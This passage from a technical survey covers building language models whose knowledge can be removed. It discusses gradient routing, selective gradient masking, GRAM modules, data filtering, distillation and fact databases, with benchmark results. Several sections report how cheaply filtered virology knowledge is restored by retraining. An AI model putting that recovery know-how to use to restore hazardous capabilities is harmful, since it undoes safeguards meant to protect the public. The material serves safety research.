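For MEMIT, which changed three layers here, the theory predicts a capacity of 38 edits. Guo writes that retention stayed above 90% until about 25 edits, but by these figures it fell below 90% soon after 15. The figure of 13 is not a limit for editing in general either, since Qwen3-8B lost only two points on MMLU between 1,000 and 10,000 batch-equivalent edits. Guo does allow a larger budget for higher-rank changes and calls $K^*$ a design guideline that individual series of edits may exceed without harm.

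Even a sound version of the proof would not resolve the original conflict. Guo's "generalisation" covers only the edited key and does not require the new fact to carry over to paraphrases or consequences. "Locality" covers every other stored item, so a change to the Eiffel Tower's country counts as damage, even though the country should change when an edit moves the tower to Rome. The argument also depends on how training happened to arrange the keys. Guo acknowledges that a network trained to keep its stored features in separate directions might allow more selective edits.

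## Networks built with removable knowledge

Methods for editing and unlearning start with a trained network, where knowledge is stored wherever that reduced the prediction error during training. A developer who hasn't trained the network yet can instead arrange training so that chosen knowledge collects in weights set aside for it, or keep that knowledge out of the training data. If all of a model's information about the Eiffel Tower is stored in 64 known neurons, a developer can delete it by setting those neurons to zero, without using causal tracing to find it first.

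### Which text may change which weights

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. The training procedure works backwards from the prediction error on a text to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these adjustments, depending on the text.

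Let $L$ be the error on one text, $v$ the output of one component and $u$ the output of a later component that uses $v$. Gradient routing replaces the usual rule for passing the error signal backwards with

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no error signal passes back from $u$ to $v$, so training on the text can't adjust the weights behind $v$ by that path. The developer chooses the values of $\alpha$ for each kind of text. They affect what the model learns from that text, but not its predictions on it.

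For removing knowledge from language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: the developer adds new neurons, with random weights, to some of the layers.
2. Route: the developer trains the whole model from scratch. Most text adjusts all the weights as usual. On selected words in the texts marked for removal, the original weights in the expanded layers learn more slowly, stop learning or even move in the opposite direction, while the new neurons learn normally.
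3. Ablate: the developer deletes the new neurons, then briefly trains the model on other text to repair the damage.

Routing works better than leaving the marked texts out of the training data when the developer has failed to mark some of the relevant texts. Suppose a model's score for "Paris" after the tower's name is $a + b$, where $a$ is an ordinary weight and $b$ belongs to a new neuron. Both start at zero, and training pushes their sum towards 4. The developer has marked four fifths of the texts about the tower, and these adjust only $b$. The remaining fifth adjust both weights equally. If the texts arrive in random order and each makes a small adjustment, $b$ grows five times as fast as $a$, and training ends with $a$ at about 0.67 and $b$ at about 3.33. Deleting the new neuron leaves a score of 0.67. If the developer had left out the marked texts instead, the unmarked fifth could have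 pushed $a$ to 4.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the new neurons predict the marked material well, similar unmarked texts cause little error, so the rest of the network tends to learn less from them. In a model with 303 million weights, the team routed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Words they hadn't routed, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number.

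They first tested removal on a model with 28 million weights that they had trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the stories. When some of these were unmarked, routing removed more than filtering the data. When all were marked, filtering resisted relearning best. Routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage routing caused, which grew with the amount of text they routed.

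In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about five on hazardous biology texts and about seven on ordinary web pages. After 32 steps of repair and brief retraining on two biology passages, perplexity was still about 20% above its original level on the biology texts, compared with 3% on the web pages. This shows that the neurons held something specific to biology, but it is modest evidence of removal, since most of the increase had gone after very little retraining.

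### Stricter separation

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the material to remove, and treats training text in three ways:

| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for removal | All | Only the reserved ones |
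| Marked as safe to keep | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unmarked or uncertain | All | All |

The original method blocks the error signal at certain activations, which also distorts what earlier layers learn. The material to be removed can still change some weights outside the reserved part. Selective gradient masking first computes the adjustments for all weights as usual, then discards those for the weights that shouldn't learn. The procedure in the middle row of the table trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, which prepares it for their deletion.

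Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They had reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for that knowledge. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the first model predicted biology text worse than both comparison models. The method also reduced general ability by as much as losing about 5% or 6% of the training computation would.

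They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The masked model needed about two thirds as many to recover, which is close to learning the subject again, whereas the RMU model needed about a tenth. These results come from a small model, however, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted text because models this size can't answer questions about dangerous biology well enough to be tested that way.

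### Modules that can be switched off

A developer may want to make some dangerous knowledge available only to users with a good reason to have it. For example, a vaccine laboratory might need virology that the developer would prefer to leave out of the public version. Training a separate filtered model for each kind of user would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the versions from one training run.

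GRAM adds several small MLP modules beside the main one in each layer. The combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, $E_i$ is the module for topic $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology text runs through the main MLP and the virology module, and always adjusts the module. It also adjusts the rest of the network some of the time, with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the subject outside the module. On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on too, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

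The main experiments used models with 800 million weights. The core learned from general web text, scientific papers and code. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The rest of the network also learned from half of the batches on these four topics, so the separation was looser than in selective gradient masking.

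Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A "compute ratio" of 0.6 on a topic means that the model predicts text on that topic as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for topics the developer keeps and 0 for topics the developer removes. In a smaller test with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics kept, and separate filtered models averaged 0.96. With its module for deadline stories turned off, GRAM still scored 0.61 on those stories, and the filtered model scored 0.65. Much of what helps predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English, which both models had learned from other stories.

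GRAM also closely matched filtering on the four realistic topics, with one training run instead of five. Its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and the model kept its performance on virology when the other modules were also on. Across models from 50 million to five billion weights, the gap between kept and removed topics grew with model size, though Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once.

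Relearning was also about as hard as after filtering, and much harder than after unlearning applied to a finished model. But the test used only about half a million tokens per topic, far fewer than Shilov and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover part of a topic if retrained on many more tokens.

A simpler design did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains the core without any of the special material, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each topic. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once, and they depended more on accurate labels.

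### Leaving the material out

Filtering the training data is the simplest way to keep knowledge out of a network. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without texts relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A more selective version, used in the final phase, ran the flagged documents through a second model and kept those classified as harmless.

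The filtered models did no worse on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at chance level when the test measured their preference for the full text of each answer. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge, although it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

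Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, without noticeably reducing its useful abilities.

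Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a 10,000-step retraining run takes about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor and costs around $50, if the attacker already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues had needed a day and a half on 80 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours, to filter the data.

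Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids much as a language model predicts missing words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. Filtering also made the largest model less accurate at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with the average correlation falling by 0.124. Most of this loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best, while some other families showed almost no change.

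The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Matching the unfiltered model's general predictions of viral proteins cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and about $1 for the one with 150 million weights. Even the largest needed less than 0.5% of the tokens used in its original training. Filtering is selective here, but it doesn't stop anyone with the weights, the missing data and a small budget from restoring these predictions.

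The retraining supplied the viral knowledge, so this result doesn't mean that the knowledge was still in the weights. Filtering may meet the recovery standard and still give little protection, because people can teach the model what was filtered out.

### Training a new network on an unlearned one

A developer with a finished network can follow unlearning with distillation, which trains a freshly initialised network, the student, to give the same probabilities as an existing one, the teacher. If unlearning has stopped the teacher from giving Paris as the tower's location, the student cannot learn that fact from the teacher's answers, even if the teacher still stores it. Distilling the network with a hidden switch between a filtered and an ordinary copy would reproduce only the filtered copy's behaviour.

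Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that students trained this way resisted relearning much better than their teachers. Training a student from nothing costs a great deal of computation, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. If $\theta$ is the teacher's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts at

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

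where $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher it replaces. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy, including any hidden knowledge. With $\alpha = 1$ nothing of the teacher is left in the weights. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more hidden knowledge but makes the distillation longer.

At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. Those figures come from small models with language and arithmetic tasks, but Lee and colleagues also found improvements on WMDP, a more realistic test. The result still depends on how well the teacher suppresses the material, since a teacher that still answers "Paris" to some prompts can pass that knowledge to the student.

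### Facts in a separate memory

Facts can also go into a database from the start of training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to look facts up. In its training texts, a lookup comes before certain facts. When the model reaches "The Eiffel Tower is located in", it writes a query with the subject and the relation, and the database returns "Paris". The training error leaves out the returned words:

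$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $V$ is the set of positions that hold values from the database. The model learns when to look something up and how to use the answer, but this sentence doesn't train it to predict "Paris" by itself. An editor can later change the entry to Rome, as in any database.

Other designs store whole passages instead of single facts. *SILO Language Models* (Min and colleagues, 2023) trains a network on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and puts legally riskier text in a store that the network searches while it runs. On types of text missing from the network's training data, the store closed about 90% of the performance gap between the network and a model trained on a broader mixture of text. If a publisher objects, the developer can delete that publisher's books from the store without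 retraining the network.

In both designs, the main network must still learn grammar, reasoning and enough general knowledge to look up the right fact. It also learns facts that the developer didn't move to the store. For example, a travel story about visitors who walk from the Louvre along the Seine to the Eiffel Tower teaches the network to associate the tower with Paris, even if no sentence in the story triggers a lookup.

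Editing methods such as GRACE and MeLLo add an external store only after ordinary training, so the network itself still holds the old facts. A network that has relied on a database throughout training should recall fewer facts without it.

### How the designs meet the five conditions

These designs do better on some of the five conditions for control than on others:

| Design | Location and reading | Replacement | Erasure | Selectivity |
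|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No location needed, and nothing to read | None | Good for facts that the remaining text doesn't imply | Good in the published tests |
| Gradient routing and its successors | Known weights for a topic, but no readable facts | Not shown for single facts | Close to filtering in small models | Some loss of general ability |
| Distilling an unlearned model | None | None | Good in small tests | Depends on the unlearned teacher |
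| Database used throughout training | Exact and readable for facts in the database | Works when the model looks the fact up | Fails for facts that the weights have also learned | Can change one entry at a time |
| Store added to an ordinary network | Exact and readable for the edits | Works while the store is attached | None | Depends on retrieving the right entry |

Routed networks come closest to storing knowledge at a known location in the weights, but the location is known only for a whole topic. Turning off a "Paris" module would presumably remove facts about the Louvre along with those about the Eiffel Tower. Roland and colleagues found that turning off a module mainly affected a small number of words specific to its topic, and that gradually turning it up from zero to full strength gradually restored the topic. These results show which topic a module covers, but there is no list of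 the facts it contains, and reading them would require the same tools as in any other network.

Only the databases support replacing one fact with another. They meet several of the conditions because they store each fact in an ordinary record outside the weights.

### Missed, inferred and unforeseen knowledge

Labels for training data are rarely accurate. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used to find hazardous biology is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If it flagged fewer documents, the developer would keep more useful text but miss more of the dangerous text.

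Absorption helps remove knowledge from texts that a developer misses when labelling. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, GRAM's compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from missed texts ends up outside the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

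Spanish is unusually easy to remove because it shares few words with English. Separating the Eiffel Tower's location from everything else about Paris would be harder. Absorption also can't protect what the model learned from harmless text that the developer marked by mistake, so that knowledge may disappear with the reserved weights.

Even with perfect labels, a model that has never read where the tower stands might work it out from the names of the streets around it. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar when they trained their largest filtered model to predict measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins. On viral proteins, this closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and an unfiltered model that hadn't had the extra training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still didn't catch up.

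Closely related material can help even more. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes experiments on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. The researchers trained a version with seven billion weights on related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, it could predict the kind of virus that the filter had excluded. The underlying study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that simple probes could extract some dangerous signals from the model without retraining it. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the missing ability came back.

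By contrast, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the models did worse mainly on those families and learned the others as usual. Knowledge may carry over well between close relatives but poorly between families. If so, a developer would also have to remove the relatives of a dangerous virus, and would lose more of the useful biology.

Neither filtering training data nor deleting a module stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way, for example by a search tool.

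The hardest topics for GRAM to handle are those nobody thought to mark, because it needs a module and labelled examples for each topic before training begins. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 story topics at once and still got a clear separation, so a developer could cover a long list. But if a new kind of cyberattack becomes important a year after training, the relevant knowledge will be spread through the core. The developer will then have to use the same unlearning methods as for any other network, or add a new module and do the retraining that GRAM was meant to avoid.

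### Who gains control

These designs mostly give control to whoever trains the model. The developer decides which topics get their own weights, which texts belong to each topic and how strictly to separate them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it also decides which modules are on for each customer, and customers can't see the setting. It can also delete a module before releasing the weights. People who download the model and want that knowledge back then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which the protein experiments suggest may take little effort.

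Outsiders can share this control if the developer releases the weights with every module in place and explains what each one is for. Anyone could then switch off virology in their own copy without having to find where the network stores it. They could also leave it on, so a release like this doesn't restrict anybody.

Someone who receives the weights after the deletion can't tell from the missing module how much of the topic the core learned from unmarked text. They would need to run the relearning tests that unlearning requires and ideally compare the results with those of an ordinary model trained on the same data, which usually only the developer could provide. They also can't add to the topics the developer made removable. If the developer set aside weights for virology but not for landmarks, a person who wants to remove the Eiffel Tower's location still has to look for it in the core.
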